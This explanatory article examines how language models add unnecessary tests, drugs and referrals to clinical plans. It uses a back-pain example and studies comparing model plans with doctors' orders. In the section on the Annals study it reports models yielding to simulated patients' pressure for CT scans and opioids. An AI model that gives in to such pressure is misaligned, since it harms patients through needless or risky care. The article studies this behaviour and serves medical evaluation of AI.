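# Unnecessary tests and treatments in clinical plans written by language models

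## What makes a test or treatment unnecessary?

Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary prose. When asked what to do for a patient, a model typically gives a management plan, which is a list of tests, drugs, referrals, advice and follow-up. These plans often include items the patient does not need. Health researchers studied the same fault in doctors long before language models existed, and most of the terms for it come from their work.

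A hypothetical 40-year-old office worker has had lower back pain for a week. She has had no fall or fever, has never had cancer and takes no steroids. Her leg strength, bladder and bowels are normal. Doctors would call this acute nonspecific low back pain, where "acute" means it has lasted less than four weeks and "nonspecific" means nothing points to a particular cause. Two models each write her a plan. The short plan contains advice to keep moving, a suggestion to take ibuprofen and a list of symptoms that should bring her back, such as leg weakness. The long plan contains the same three items plus an MRI scan of the lower spine and a panel of blood tests.

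The short plan is close to what current reviews advise. In *Acute Low Back Pain*, Earwood, Doles and Russell (2025) recommend starting with activity, heat and anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen, and considering scans and blood tests only if the pain lasts more than eight weeks despite treatment. They also advise against routine use of acetaminophen (paracetamol) or opioids, so even a change of painkiller could replace an appropriate treatment with an unnecessary one.

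### Sound medicine for someone else

Both additions in the long plan are appropriate for some other patients. MRI is the right test for someone with back pain who suddenly cannot pass urine and has gone numb around the groin. Those can be signs of cauda equina syndrome, in which something presses on the nerves at the base of the spine. The American College of Radiology's *Low Back Pain* rates MRI "usually appropriate" in that case and when the doctor suspects cancer or infection. The office worker has none of the warning signs, which doctors call red flags. According to JUCM's *Deep Dive Into Nonspecific Low Back Pain Offers Diagnostic Approach*, which summarises a 2026 review in the medical journal JAMA, fracture, cancer, infection and cauda equina syndrome are each found in fewer than 1% of people who seek care for low back pain. A scan of her spine would more probably show worn discs,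 which are common in adults who have no pain.

The blood panel is also appropriate for some patients. EBSCO, a publisher of clinical reference material, recommends a blood count and two markers of inflammation (the erythrocyte sedimentation rate and C-reactive protein) when a doctor is concerned about infection or inflammatory disease, and lists calcium and alkaline phosphatase as tests that may point to cancer in the spine. Corwell (2020), writing for emergency physicians, notes that the two inflammation markers detect 84–100% of spinal infections, but that laboratory tests are seldom needed for early low back pain.

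Some arithmetic reconciles those two remarks. Suppose that a marker is raised in 90% of people with a spinal infection and, to assume a figure, in 10% of people without one. If 1,000 people with back pain are tested and 10 of them have an infection, which is a generous estimate, the result is positive in 9 of the 10 and in 99 of the other 990, so about 92% of the positive results are false alarms. If 1,000 people with fever and a tender spine are tested and 300 of them have an infection, 270 positives are real and 70 are false, so only about 21% are false alarms. The test is equally accurate in both groups, but the share of false alarms is lower in the second because infection is more common there.

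A surplus recommendation is a test or treatment whose expected benefit to the patient does not exceed its expected harm, even if it would suit another patient. The long plan's MRI and blood panel are both surplus recommendations. The older, related term "low-value care" covers services that bring little or no benefit to patients in a specified clinical situation. Fraser, Lambooij and colleagues (2024) give routine imaging for nonspecific low back pain as their first example in *Factors associated with patients' demand for low-value care*.

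An unnecessary recommendation differs from a factual error. If a plan gave ten times the correct dose of ibuprofen, anyone with a pharmacy handbook could catch the mistake without knowing who the patient was. The long plan has no such mistake. MRI does show pressure on the nerves, and inflammation markers do rise with infection. A reader who checked each statement against a textbook would find nothing wrong. To find the fault, the reader would have to consider what the test results could change for this patient.

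Most of the harm in her case would come from what happens after the scan. MRI uses no radiation, but a finding can start a cascade, the chain of further tests and treatments set off by one result, often a false or harmless one. Choosing Wisely Canada's *Ordering Routine Blood Work* describes a healthy 55-year-old whose doctor orders a blood count "just in case". The white cell count comes back slightly off, which leads to a phone call, repeat tests and perhaps a specialist referral. A test can also lead to overdiagnosis, the correct detection of a condition that would never have harmed the patient.

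### Counting the errors

Recommending something that should not be done is an error of commission, and failing to recommend something that should be done is an error of omission. The long plan contains two errors of commission. Leaving out the instructions on when to return would be an error of omission, and arguably a more dangerous one, because those instructions protect the rare patient whose back pain seems simple but has a serious cause.

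Two fractions from the study of search engines measure this. Precision is the share of recommended items that are appropriate, and recall is the share of appropriate items that are recommended. Assume for now that exactly three items are appropriate for the office worker: the advice to keep moving, the ibuprofen and the return instructions.

| Plan | Items recommended | Appropriate items among them | Precision | Recall |
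|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short plan | 3 | 3 | 3/3 = 100% | 3/3 = 100% |
| Long plan | 5 | 3 | 3/5 = 60% | 3/3 = 100% |
| Long plan, with its five blood tests counted singly | 9 | 3 | 3/9 = 33% | 3/3 = 100% |
| Short plan without the return instructions | 2 | 2 | 2/2 = 100% | 2/3 = 67% |

A study that reports only recall, the share of the right steps that a plan includes, would score both the short plan and the long one at 100%, and would give the same score to a model that recommended every test in the hospital. Precision differs between the two plans, but it depends on how items are counted. The long plan's precision falls from 60% to 33% if the blood panel counts as five tests (the blood count, the two inflammation markers, calcium and alkaline phosphatase), although the patient would give the same tube or two of blood either way. Precision figures are therefore hard to compare between studies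 that divide plans into items differently.

### Who decides what is appropriate?

Calculating either fraction also requires a reference standard to judge the plan against. Researchers mostly use a guideline, a panel of experts or the orders that the treating doctor gave. Some then turn the standard into a rubric, which is a list of criteria that each add or subtract points.

One advantage of guidelines is that they were written before anyone saw the model's answer. The best-known guidelines against overuse are the Choosing Wisely lists. The foundation of the American Board of Internal Medicine started the campaign in 2012, and in it medical societies name tests and treatments in their own fields that doctors should question. BenefitsPRO (2021) reported that the US lists had grown from 45 items to more than 600 in nine years, while the use of low-value care had fallen only modestly. More than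 a dozen items concern acute low back pain (Lin, 2021, *Can Choosing Wisely prevent acute low back pain from becoming chronic?*), and five societies advise against imaging when the pain is nonspecific (Reed and Pearson, *Choosing Wisely® Recommendation Analysis*). One of the five, the American Academy of Family Physicians, advises doctors in *Imaging for Low Back Pain* not to image in the first six weeks unless red flags are present, because early imaging raises costs without improving outcomes.

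By that rule, the office worker's MRI is clearly unnecessary. Judging the blood panel requires a different guideline. MedStar Family Choice (2024), a US health plan, cites a joint guideline from the American College of Physicians and the American Pain Society that advises against routine imaging "or other diagnostic tests" for nonspecific back pain. However, a list of things to avoid can only identify what a plan wrongly includes, not what it wrongly leaves out.

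Reviews of the same evidence also disagree. The JAMA review supports spinal manipulation for acute back pain, but *Nonpharmacologic and Nonsurgical Treatment of Low Back Pain in Adults* (Leggit and Pawelczyk, 2026), which summarises reviews by the Cochrane research network, does not. A model that referred the office worker for manipulation would be judged right or wrong depending on which publication the researchers had picked.

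Expert panels exist largely because guidelines and trials don't cover many patients. They usually use the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed in the 1980s. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) describes the steps. Researchers review the literature and list from about 200 to more than 3,000 patient types, each specific enough that one answer should fit everyone in it. Every panellist then rates the procedure for each type on a scale from 1 to 9. A 1 means that the expected harms greatly outweigh the expected benefits, a 9 means the reverse, and a 5 means either that the two are about equal or that the panellist cannot judge. The panellists first rate alone, then meet for a day or two to discuss their differences and rate again, with no pressure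 to agree.

The panel's median rating determines whether a procedure is inappropriate (1 to 3), uncertain (4 to 6) or appropriate (7 to 9) for that patient type. If the panel is badly split, the procedure counts as uncertain whatever its median. An appropriate procedure is one whose expected benefit exceeds its expected harm by enough to make it worth doing, without considering cost.

The American College of Radiology uses this method for its ratings, as *ACR Appropriateness Criteria® Low Back Pain* (Hutchins, Peckham, Shah and colleagues, 2021) explains. For acute back pain without red flags, every kind of imaging scores 1 or 2, according to *An Image-Based Review of the ACR Appropriateness Criteria for Low Back Pain*. For suspected cauda equina syndrome, the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries cites a 9 for MRI from an older edition of the same criteria. The rating for MRI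 can therefore fall at or near either end of the scale, depending on the patient.

Some treatments are neither clearly appropriate nor clearly inappropriate. In *The impact of patient preferences and costs on the appropriateness*, panels rated spinal manipulation for chronic back pain, and their average medians fell between 5.0 and 5.4, in the middle of the scale. Anyone who grades a model's plan has to decide whether to count such items as errors, which lowers the model's precision, or as correct, which raises it.

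The method also has a stricter grade, "necessary", and recall means more when measured against necessary care than against everything defensible. Fitch and colleagues call a procedure necessary only if it is appropriate, has a reasonable chance of bringing a benefit that is not small, and would be improper to withhold. Much appropriate care does not meet that definition. The JAMA review supports heat, manipulation, massage, acupuncture and muscle relaxants for acute back pain, alongside drugs like ibuprofen. Adding those five to the office worker's list of appropriate items lowers the short plan's recall from 100% to 3/8, or 38%, though no sensible doctor would fault the plan for leaving them all out. Many of these treatments are alternatives. For example, the American College of Physicians' 2017 guideline, summarised in *Low Back Pain* in the journal American Family Physician, leaves the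 choice between an anti-inflammatory drug and a muscle relaxant to the patient's preference and the risks of each.

The treating doctor's orders are the easiest standard to obtain, because medical records already contain them. They may also reflect something the doctor noticed while examining the patient but didn't write down. But they include the doctor's mistakes too. Choosing Wisely Canada describes a 45-year-old, much like the office worker, with two weeks of back pain and no red flags. The doctor first recommends ibuprofen, then requests imaging "just to be safe" under pressure from the worried patient. If that record were the standard, a model would be marked correct for recommending the scan and marked down for an omission if it didn't. According to MedStar Family Choice, about a quarter of patients aged 18 to 50 who had imaging for acute back pain had no identifiable reason for the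 scan.

If the office worker were 78 and the rest of her story stayed the same, the standards would no longer give the same answer. AAFP does not list age by itself among its red flags, so the MRI would still seem unnecessary by its rule. The radiologists' panel has a separate category for back pain in an "elderly individual" and rates MRI usually appropriate there. Under the third standard, the answer would depend on whether her doctor ordered the MRI that day.

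### How often doctors do the same

Doctors also overuse care, so a model's unnecessary recommendations need to be compared with theirs. In a large study published in JAMA Internal Medicine in July 2026, Jonathan Vandergrift, a researcher at the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), and colleagues examined the care given to patients of 7,089 general internists. The internists had enrolled in ABIM's continuing knowledge assessment, a set of 30 questions every quarter. The study checked which of 25 low-value services were received by their patients, nearly 900,000 people on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people. About 30% of the patients received at least one of the services, according to ABIM's *Study associates higher LKA scores with lower use of low-value services* (2026).

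Doctors' knowledge made a small difference. The rate of low-value care was 28.6% among patients of the top-scoring quarter of doctors and 31.0% among patients of the bottom quarter. In HealthDay's (2026) breakdown by type of service, the gap was widest for diagnostic and preventive tests (8.7% against 10.4%) and much smaller for imaging (13.2% against 13.8%), which includes the office worker's MRI. The study is observational, and ABIM has an interest in showing that its assessment matters, but neither point much weakens the finding that the best-scoring doctors' patients received low-value care at nearly the same rate as other patients.

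Younger people fare only a little better. CommonWealth Beacon, a Massachusetts news outlet, reported that one in four commercially insured residents of the state received at least one low-value service in 2024. These figures count people who received a service on a fixed list over a year, whereas precision counts items in a plan for a single visit, so a model with 70% precision does not necessarily match the internists.

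If doctors who know more order nearly as much care as those who know less, lack of knowledge can explain only part of the overuse. Fraser and colleagues list the explanations doctors give: they want to keep a good relationship with the patient, they lack time to explain why a test would not help, and in some countries they earn a fee for each service. They also fear missing a diagnosis and being sued for it. Ordering care mainly to avoid blame or liability is called defensive medicine.

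## How much more do language models recommend than doctors?

For the same patients, current language models recommend care that costs about three times as much as the care doctors write down. Dvir Aran of the Technion in Israel, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert of Stanford and their colleagues measured the difference in a study published in the journal NEJM AI in October 2026. Cost is only a rough guide to need, since a cheap test can be pointless and an expensive one essential. Studies in which healthy people acted out a known illness assess need more directly, and they also found a great deal of unnecessary care.

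### Two hundred visits, priced

Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) describes a study based on 200 real, de-identified notes from outpatient and emergency visits in the United States. The notes came from MTSamples, a public collection, according to TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026). For each note, 24 AI systems received the information the patient had presented with, and each wrote its own plan. The researchers compared each plan with the one the treating doctor had recorded, and priced every test and referral at 2026 Medicare rates. Separate language models, rather than people, listed the orders in both the doctors' plans and the AI systems' plans.

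Twenty of the systems were general-purpose models. Their plans averaged $314 a visit, compared with $97 for the doctors' plans. The system with the cheapest plans averaged $209, more than twice the doctors' average, and the one with the most expensive plans averaged $599, about six times the doctors' average. The table combines these totals with testing costs from TechTarget and drug counts from Yesil's *AI Medical Suggestions Cost Triple Human Doctors* (2026).

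| Recommended per visit | Doctors | General-purpose models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and referrals together | $97 | $314 | 3.2 |
| Tests | $71 | $176 | 2.5 |
| Referrals (total minus tests) | $26 | $138 | 5.3 |
| New drugs | 0.59 | 1.14 | 1.9 |

The referral row comes from subtraction, but it agrees with Yesil's breakdown of the gap into $105 for tests and $111 for referrals. Those two amounts make up the whole gap, so it does not include the extra drugs. The table also explains an apparent disagreement between the press accounts. TechTarget reports that the models recommended prescriptions and referrals two to five times more than doctors did, while Stanford Health Policy reports that they recommended nearly twice as many new drugs. The lower end of TechTarget's range probably refers to drugs and the upper end to referrals.

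Tests and referrals added about the same amount in dollars, but referrals rose by a much larger percentage because the doctors made so few. If a first visit to a specialist costs about $140, the referral costs imply that the doctors referred roughly one patient in five and the models recommended about one referral per visit.

These averages also limit the models' precision when measured against the doctors' notes. The models recommended 1.14 drugs for every 0.59 in the notes, so even if they included every new drug the doctors prescribed, at most 52% of their recommended drugs could match. The share would be lower if the models sometimes chose a different drug from the doctor's.

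The other four systems were products built for medicine, but they were no more selective than the general-purpose models. Yesil reports that their plans cost 2.7 to 3.5 times as much as the doctors', or about $260 to $340 a visit. That is in the middle of the range for the general-purpose models, and the cheapest of those models' plans cost less than any medical system's. When instructed to keep costs down, the general-purpose models wrote cheaper plans, but these still cost more than the doctors'.

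### When the doctor ordered no test

The doctors ordered no tests in 133 of the 200 visits (66.5%), and most of the models' extra testing was in those visits. Stanford Health Policy reports that every AI system recommended tests in those visits, while TechTarget reports that the systems did so in 45% to 79% of them. These accounts can both be true if Stanford's means that every system recommended tests in many of the visits, but not all. By TechTarget's figures, the system that added tests least often recommended none in about 73 of the 133 visits, and the system that added them most often recommended none in about 28.

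The doctors did all their testing in the remaining 67 visits, where it averaged $212 a visit, more than the models' average of $176 over all visits. The doctors and the models therefore differed less in how much testing they ordered for a sick patient than in how often they ordered none.

The tests that models most often added were the same few blood tests:

- a complete blood count, which counts red cells, white cells and platelets
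- a comprehensive metabolic panel, which covers blood sugar, salts, and kidney and liver function
- haemoglobin A1c, which reflects average blood sugar over about three months
- thyroid-stimulating hormone, which screens for an over- or underactive thyroid
- a lipid panel, which measures cholesterol and other blood fats

None of these tests would help explain the office worker's week of back pain, but some might still be due. If she were overweight and nobody had checked her for diabetes, an A1c test would be sensible preventive care. The panel is hard to fault in the abstract because almost any adult is a candidate for one of the five tests at some time. But without her earlier results, a model cannot determine whether she is due for one now.

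The panel probably does more to explain how often the models added tests than how much those tests cost. Medicare has paid roughly $60 in recent years for the five tests together, so a model that ordered all five at all 200 visits would add about $60 to the average cost per visit. The actual excess for testing was $105, so much of it must have come from more expensive tests, most likely scans.

TechTarget reports that nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed clinical guidelines and included tests or other orders that the doctor had missed. A comparison that treats the doctor's note as correct would count these better plans as excessive. The additions in the other four-fifths may not all have been unnecessary, because guidelines do not cover many of the situations that doctors see. But if the models had mainly been catching doctors' oversights, the share of plans with guideline-backed additions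 should have been much higher.

### What a visit note leaves out

A note may not list everything a doctor ordered. In an emergency department, a nurse may have drawn blood before the doctor arrived, or the doctor may have ordered a scan electronically without mentioning it in the note. These omissions make doctors look more restrained than they were. The share of visits without tests, 66.5%, is especially sensitive to them because a single unrecorded blood test can put a visit in the wrong group.

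However, orders missing from the notes are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The doctors' true spending would equal the models' if the notes contained only 31% of the cost of what the doctors ordered ($97 out of $314), or 40% for testing alone. Notes that incomplete would be of little use to the next doctor.

The more serious limitation is that the doctor had met the patient. A doctor who has pressed on the office worker's spine and watched her walk to the door has information that may never be written down. The doctor may also know that her cholesterol was normal in the spring, or that she can easily come back next week. With that knowledge, it is reasonable to wait. A model that has only a description of the visit faces more uncertainty, and ordering a test is one way to reduce it. Part of the difference between $314 and $97 is therefore due to the doctor having more information. The study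 cannot show how large that part is, because it had no second group of doctors who wrote plans from the description alone.

The notes also made the task easier for the models. A doctor had already questioned each patient and chosen which details to record, so the models did not have to pick out the relevant facts from a conversation. MTSamples is public, so some of the models may have trained on these notes, including the doctors' plans. If they had memorized any of those plans, their own would have been closer to the doctors', and the study would understate the gap.

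A doctor's note and a model's plan are also hard to compare because the note records decisions, whereas a model asked for a plan may also list possibilities, such as "MRI if the pain has not improved in six weeks". That would be reasonable advice for the office worker, and it would cost nothing today. But if the model that extracts the orders counts it as an MRI, the plan's price will include a scan that she will probably never have.

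A panel of specialists could sort the possible tests for each patient into essential, conditional and unnecessary. This could identify unnecessary tests better than comparing total prices, which counts a test at the same price whether or not the patient needs it. For example, an A1c test might be essential for a patient with great thirst and weight loss, conditional for someone whose last result is unknown, and unnecessary for someone who had a normal result a month ago.

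Finally, the $216 gap shows how far the models exceeded ordinary practice. Their excess over what patients needed could be smaller, because doctors leave out some useful care. It could also be larger, because some of the doctors' $97 presumably went to low-value care, given how common it was in the ABIM study.

### Patients with a known illness

Simulated patients avoid several of these problems. They are healthy people trained to present a particular illness the same way every time, with a fixed answer to each question they might be asked. The researchers know the diagnosis in advance and can decide on the right treatment before a doctor or chatbot recommends one. The chatbot also has to conduct the consultation itself instead of working from a doctor's summary.

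A 2025 study in npj Digital Medicine used this method with ChatGPT, DeepSeek and ERNIE Bot, which is made by the Chinese company Baidu. According to Pursuit's *The promise and peril of AI chatbots in healthcare*, the three chatbots were better than human doctors at reaching the correct diagnosis but far more likely to suggest unnecessary tests and drugs. They recommended unnecessary tests in more than 90% of cases and inappropriate drugs in more than half. In one case, a younger patient complains of wheezing and difficulty breathing that gets worse with exercise. A good doctor would confirm asthma and prescribe inhalers, but the chatbots sometimes also recommended antibiotics or an expensive CT scan.

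The better diagnosticians ordered more unnecessary care, so diagnosing a patient and deciding what can be left undone seem to be fairly separate skills, as the ABIM study also suggested for doctors. This is surprising, since doctors often order tests because they are unsure what is wrong, and a chatbot that recognises asthma more reliably should need fewer.

The 90% figure is the share of cases with at least one unnecessary test or treatment, so a case with one needless blood test counts the same as a case with ten. Longer plans are therefore more likely to be counted. Suppose that each item in a plan has an 80% chance of being appropriate, independently of the others. A ten-item plan then has an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of containing no unnecessary items, so 89% of such plans would contain at least one. A system with 80% precision could therefore have nearly the same rate as a much worse one.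 The comparison with human doctors is more informative because both are counted the same way, but a doctor who writes shorter plans still has fewer chances to include something unnecessary.

An earlier experiment shows more clearly how right and wrong items occur together, though it tested ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. In August 2023, *Quality and Accountability of ChatGPT in Health Care* used simulated patients to present nine common diseases to the chatbot, three times each. The study asked the chatbot to act as a doctor in a low- or middle-income country and checked its diagnoses and drugs against clinical guidelines.

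In those 2023 trials, GPT-3.5's first choice of drug was appropriate in 16 of 27 consultations (59%). When the researchers counted every drug it suggested, at least one was appropriate in 22 consultations (82%), so in six consultations a suitable drug appeared only after the first choice. But the longer lists also included an unnecessary or harmful drug in 23 of the 27 consultations (85%).

In 22 of the 27 consultations in 2023, GPT-3.5 recommended a drug that could help, and in 23 it recommended one that it should not have. At least 18 consultations, or two-thirds, must therefore have included both.

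The 85% rate recorded in 2023 for GPT-3.5, an older model, is imprecise because it comes from only 27 trials. If the trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 66% to 96%, but they were not fully independent because each disease appeared three times. The category also combines harmless extras with dangerous ones, so a needless vitamin would count the same as a drug the patient should never take.

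### Yes-or-no questions in the emergency department

One possible explanation for all these results is that an open request for a plan encourages a long answer, and a model may add items such as a thyroid test to make its answer longer. An older study gives some reason to doubt that this is the full explanation, because its format left no room for lists.

Williams and colleagues, writing in Nature Communications in 2024, gave emergency department notes to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, both now long superseded. For each patient, the model answered a yes-or-no question about whether to admit the patient to hospital, request imaging or prescribe antibiotics. The study compared the answers with what had actually happened to the patient. On average, GPT-4-turbo was 8% less accurate than a resident physician (a doctor in specialist training), and GPT-3.5-turbo was 24% less accurate. Healio's *Overly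 cautious ChatGPT inaccurate at prescribing correct treatment* (2024) reported that these early models tended to be too cautious, recommending X-rays and antibiotics that patients did not need.

Williams and colleagues described these older models as having high sensitivity but reduced specificity. Sensitivity, also called recall, is how often the model recommended something when the patient needed it. Specificity is how often the model did not recommend it when the patient did not need it. A model that answers "yes" to every question has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%.

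Suppose 1,000 patients come to an emergency department and 200 of them need antibiotics. Suppose also that a cautious model has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%, while a doctor has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%.

| | Treated correctly | Treated needlessly | Missed | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 190 | 320 | 10 | 37% | 67% |
| Doctor | 160 | 40 | 40 | 80% | 92% |

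The model misses 30 fewer patients who need antibiotics but prescribes them to 280 more people who do not. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on what illness the missed patients have. Most doctors would accept it for suspected meningitis but not for a sore throat. Accuracy is no guide here, because it counts a missed infection and a needless prescription as equally bad. A model with a fixed tendency to answer "yes" will make the same trade-off in both cases.

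Emergency department doctors already order many tests, and the 2024 study used their decisions as its standard. The two old models recommended even more. But the models had only the notes, whereas the doctors had examined the patients, so the earlier objection about this difference applies here too.

### Which doctors?

How much more language models recommend than doctors also depends on which doctors are in the comparison. *Evaluating Diagnostic Accuracy and Treatment Efficacy in Mental Health* compared older versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with general practitioners, psychiatrists and psychologists, using a written description of a person with depression. The systems included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so their results are historical, but the results for the human professionals are not dated in the same way.

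Among the professionals, 86% of general practitioners recommended that the patient see a counsellor, compared with 53% of psychologists and 49% of psychiatrists. Three of the four older AI tools recommended it every time, and the fourth, Claude, did so 80% of the time. On average, the older tools therefore recommended a counsellor far more often than psychiatrists did, but only slightly more often than general practitioners did. The pattern was similar for telephone counselling, which the older tools recommended in 80% to 100% of their answers and the professionals in 57% to 79%.

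The models did not recommend drugs more often than the professionals as consistently. GPT-4, now an old model, recommended antidepressants every time, but rates for the other early tools and the professionals ranged from 59% to 95%. A single vignette cannot show who was right, and a referral to a counsellor may well help a person with depression. Still, a study that recruited psychiatrists would have found a much larger gap for counselling than one that recruited general practitioners, even if the models recommended the same things.

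The NEJM AI study's result also depends on its baseline, which was 200 notes by whichever doctors happened to be in the collection. Its threefold ratio could easily be two or four with other doctors and patients. The finding that models recommend more than doctors is better supported, because it held for all 24 systems, although some studies with different tasks and scoring have found few unnecessary tests.

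## Why do some studies find that models hold back?

In October 2026, Annals of Internal Medicine published a study in which six leading language models recommended unnecessary care in only 5.4% of the cases where they should have advised against it. This result doesn't contradict the threefold cost gap that NEJM AI published the same month. The Annals study assessed the models on tests and treatments that medical societies have publicly warned against, whereas the NEJM AI study asked for whole plans.

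### Fifteen recommendations, 225 scenarios

Dean Ariel, a family doctor at the Israeli health-care provider Clalit, and Guy Laban of Ben-Gurion University led the Annals study. *Language Models Recommend Unnecessary Tests Only Rarely* (Blizovsky, 2026) reports that their team wrote 225 clinical scenarios based on 15 Choosing Wisely recommendations. In some scenarios the patient needed no intervention, and in parallel versions the researchers added details that justified one. If the office worker's story were paired this way, the right answer would be no MRI for the original and an urgent MRI for a version that added numbness around the groin and trouble passing urine.

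Without the parallel scenarios, a model could have earned a perfect score by advising against everything. *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* (Swan, 2026) reports that the six models wrongly advised against necessary care in just 0.6% of cases, a sensitivity of 99.4%. Their errors still leaned towards extra care. Their specificity was 94.6%, which means they recommended unnecessary care in 5.4% of cases, nine times the rate at which they advised against necessary care.

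A 5.4% error rate can also produce a lot of unnecessary testing if few patients need the test. Suppose 1,000 patients ask about a scan that only 20 need. At the study's rates, the models would recommend it to nearly all of the 20 and to 53 of the other 980, so 73% of the recommended scans would be unnecessary.

The errors were concentrated in a few topics. The models recommended an unnecessary electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) in 28.3% of the responses about low-risk patients. For patients with a small thyroid nodule found by chance, they recommended an unnecessary ultrasound 42.8% of the time. If all 15 topics carried equal weight in the 5.4% average, these two account for about 88% of the unnecessary recommendations, and the average rate for the other 13 is below 1%. Gueta (2026), in *Asking the Chatbot Whether to Get Tested?*, likewise reports that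 most of the errors concerned questions on which doctors disagree.

The models also disagreed with each other. Laban told Swan that on identical cases, the chatbots' rates of unnecessary recommendations ranged from below 10% to 80%. The 80% cannot be any model's rate for the whole study, because that alone would have raised the six-model average to at least 13%, and the actual average was lower. It must come from particular topics, probably the disputed ones. Two chatbots with the same low average rate could therefore give a patient with a thyroid nodule opposite advice.

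None of the scenarios included a patient who insisted on having the test, which is a serious gap because pressure from patients is one of the main reasons doctors order unnecessary care. Ariel told Gueta that models have become much better at keeping to their advice when they detect a potential danger, but that a patient can eventually persuade them to change it.

*SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested this directly with simulated emergency patients who used persuasion tactics. The models gave in to 44.0% of requests for a CT scan and 27.2% of requests for opioids. The paper suggests that models give more weight to immediate harms, like those of an opioid, than to the delayed and uncertain harms of a scan, such as radiation and incidental findings. The patients and tasks differed from those in the Annals study, so the difference between 44.0% and 5.4% does not measure the effect of insistence. Still,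 a low rate among patients who accept the first answer is weak evidence of how models respond to patients who insist.

### Three yes-or-no decisions

Short questions do not always make models hold back. In September 2026, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, put three yes-or-no questions about each patient to five models:

- Should the patient self-manage at home?
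- Should the patient come to a clinic, urgent care centre or emergency department?
- Should the patient get a medical resource, such as a laboratory test, a scan or a referral to a specialist?

The cases came from posts on a Reddit medical forum, messages to cancer doctors, medical exam questions and short structured vignettes. Ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience answered the same questions. Three of them read each case independently, and their majority answer became the reference standard.

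The paper distinguishes two kinds of error, "harm" and "overburden", which correspond roughly to errors of omission and commission. Harm covers care that a rater inappropriately recommends or withholds. In practice, this means that a patient misses necessary care, such as when the rater advises self-care for someone who should see a doctor. Overburden means recommending more care than the patient needs. The physicians had low rates of both, while most models had higher rates of overburden than the physicians.

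Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference. On each question, about 85% of the cases had the same correct answer, almost certainly that the patient needed care, because exam questions seldom describe people who should stay at home. A model that recommended a visit to everybody would be about 85% accurate. The paper also gives balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which can be combined with accuracy to estimate both kinds of error. For example, Llama-3.3-70B, a model from 2024, had an accuracy of 89.5% and a balanced accuracy of 68.6% on the question about visits. If 85% of patients needed a visit, its sensitivity was about 98% and its specificity about 39%.

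For every rater, the table gives estimates of harm as a share of the patients who needed a visit and overburden as a share of those who did not. The three models from 2024 are included for historical context.

| Rater | Accuracy on visits | Harm (estimated) | Overburden (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 94.0% | 5% | 10% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 96.4% | 3% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (2024) | 92.7% | 6% | 13% |
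| Llama-3.3-70B (2024) | 89.5% | 2% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B (2025) | 82.8% | 16% | 22% |
| MedGemma-27B (2025) | 70.1% | 29% | 35% |

Two of the older models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 from 2024, differed in accuracy by only seven percentage points, but Llama's overburden was about ten times as high. MedGemma, which Google built for medicine, missed more needed visits than any other rater and also recommended many unneeded ones. A model that recommends a lot of unnecessary care can therefore still miss patients who need help.

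Comparing the models with physicians favours the physicians, because each physician's answers helped set the standard. If three physicians answered at random, each would agree with the majority of the three 75% of the time on average, slightly better than MedGemma's average accuracy of 74.2% over all three questions. The physicians' true overburden is therefore probably higher than 10%. This bias does not affect the differences between the models, because the same standard applied to all of them.

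The wording of a case also changed the models' answers. The researchers rewrote the patients' messages to sound more emphatic, with words like "really", or less certain, with words like "maybe". They also swapped or removed the patient's gender. In cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same after the change, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points on average, while DeepSeek-R1's fell by 14.2 points. Among the older models from 2024, GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 points and Qwen2.5's by 13.0.

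One patient had stomach pain after a spicy lunch. The physicians thought the patient needed no tests or referrals, and none of the five models, including the three older ones, recommended any. When the message said that the lunch was "possibly spicy" and that the patient "might" have both diarrhoea and constipation, all five recommended a test or some other resource. Less certain wording could also have the opposite effect. A cancer patient had had pain and difficulty swallowing for a week, and the physicians thought the patient needed a visit and further investigation. After a rewrite that added little more than "some" and "likely", four of the five models, two of them from 2024, no longer recommended either.

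Newer models may be steadier, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about any study that uses only tidy scenarios written by doctors, because real patients hedge, exaggerate and leave things out.

### When adjudicators decide who was right

*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, Annals of Internal Medicine, April 2025) also reported results favourable to AI, in virtual urgent care, but the system it studied was not a language model. The system, made by K Health, combines predictive models trained on telehealth records with rules taken from guidelines. It asks the patient questions by chat and suggests diagnoses, prescriptions, laboratory tests and referrals. A doctor then sees the patient by video.

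The study covered 461 visits to the Cedars-Sinai Connect clinic in June and July 2024 for respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms. The 2024 system and the doctor agreed on the diagnosis and the whole plan in 56.8% of visits. Experienced physicians reviewed all the visits with disagreements and a sample of the rest, and rated the system's and the doctors' decisions as optimal, reasonable, inadequate or potentially harmful. If the study had used the doctors' decisions as the reference standard instead, it would have counted the system as wrong in the 43.2% of visits where the two disagreed.

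The raters judged the 2024 system's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of visits and the doctors' decisions optimal in 67.1%. They rated the system better in 20.8% of visits, the doctors better in 11.3% and the two equal in the rest. They considered 2.8% of the system's recommendations potentially harmful, compared with 4.6% of the doctors' decisions.

The reviewers gave reasons for their preferences in 111 visits where the 2024 system and the doctor received different ratings and at least one of them provided inadequate or potentially harmful care. In 16.3% of these visits, the main reason for preferring the system was that the doctor had departed from guidelines, for example by prescribing antibiotics for a viral infection. The most common reason for preferring the doctor, in 8.0%, was that the system had sent someone to the emergency department unnecessarily, such as a healthy young person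 with COVID-19. The system was apparently more restrained than the doctors in prescribing drugs but less restrained in referring people to the emergency department.

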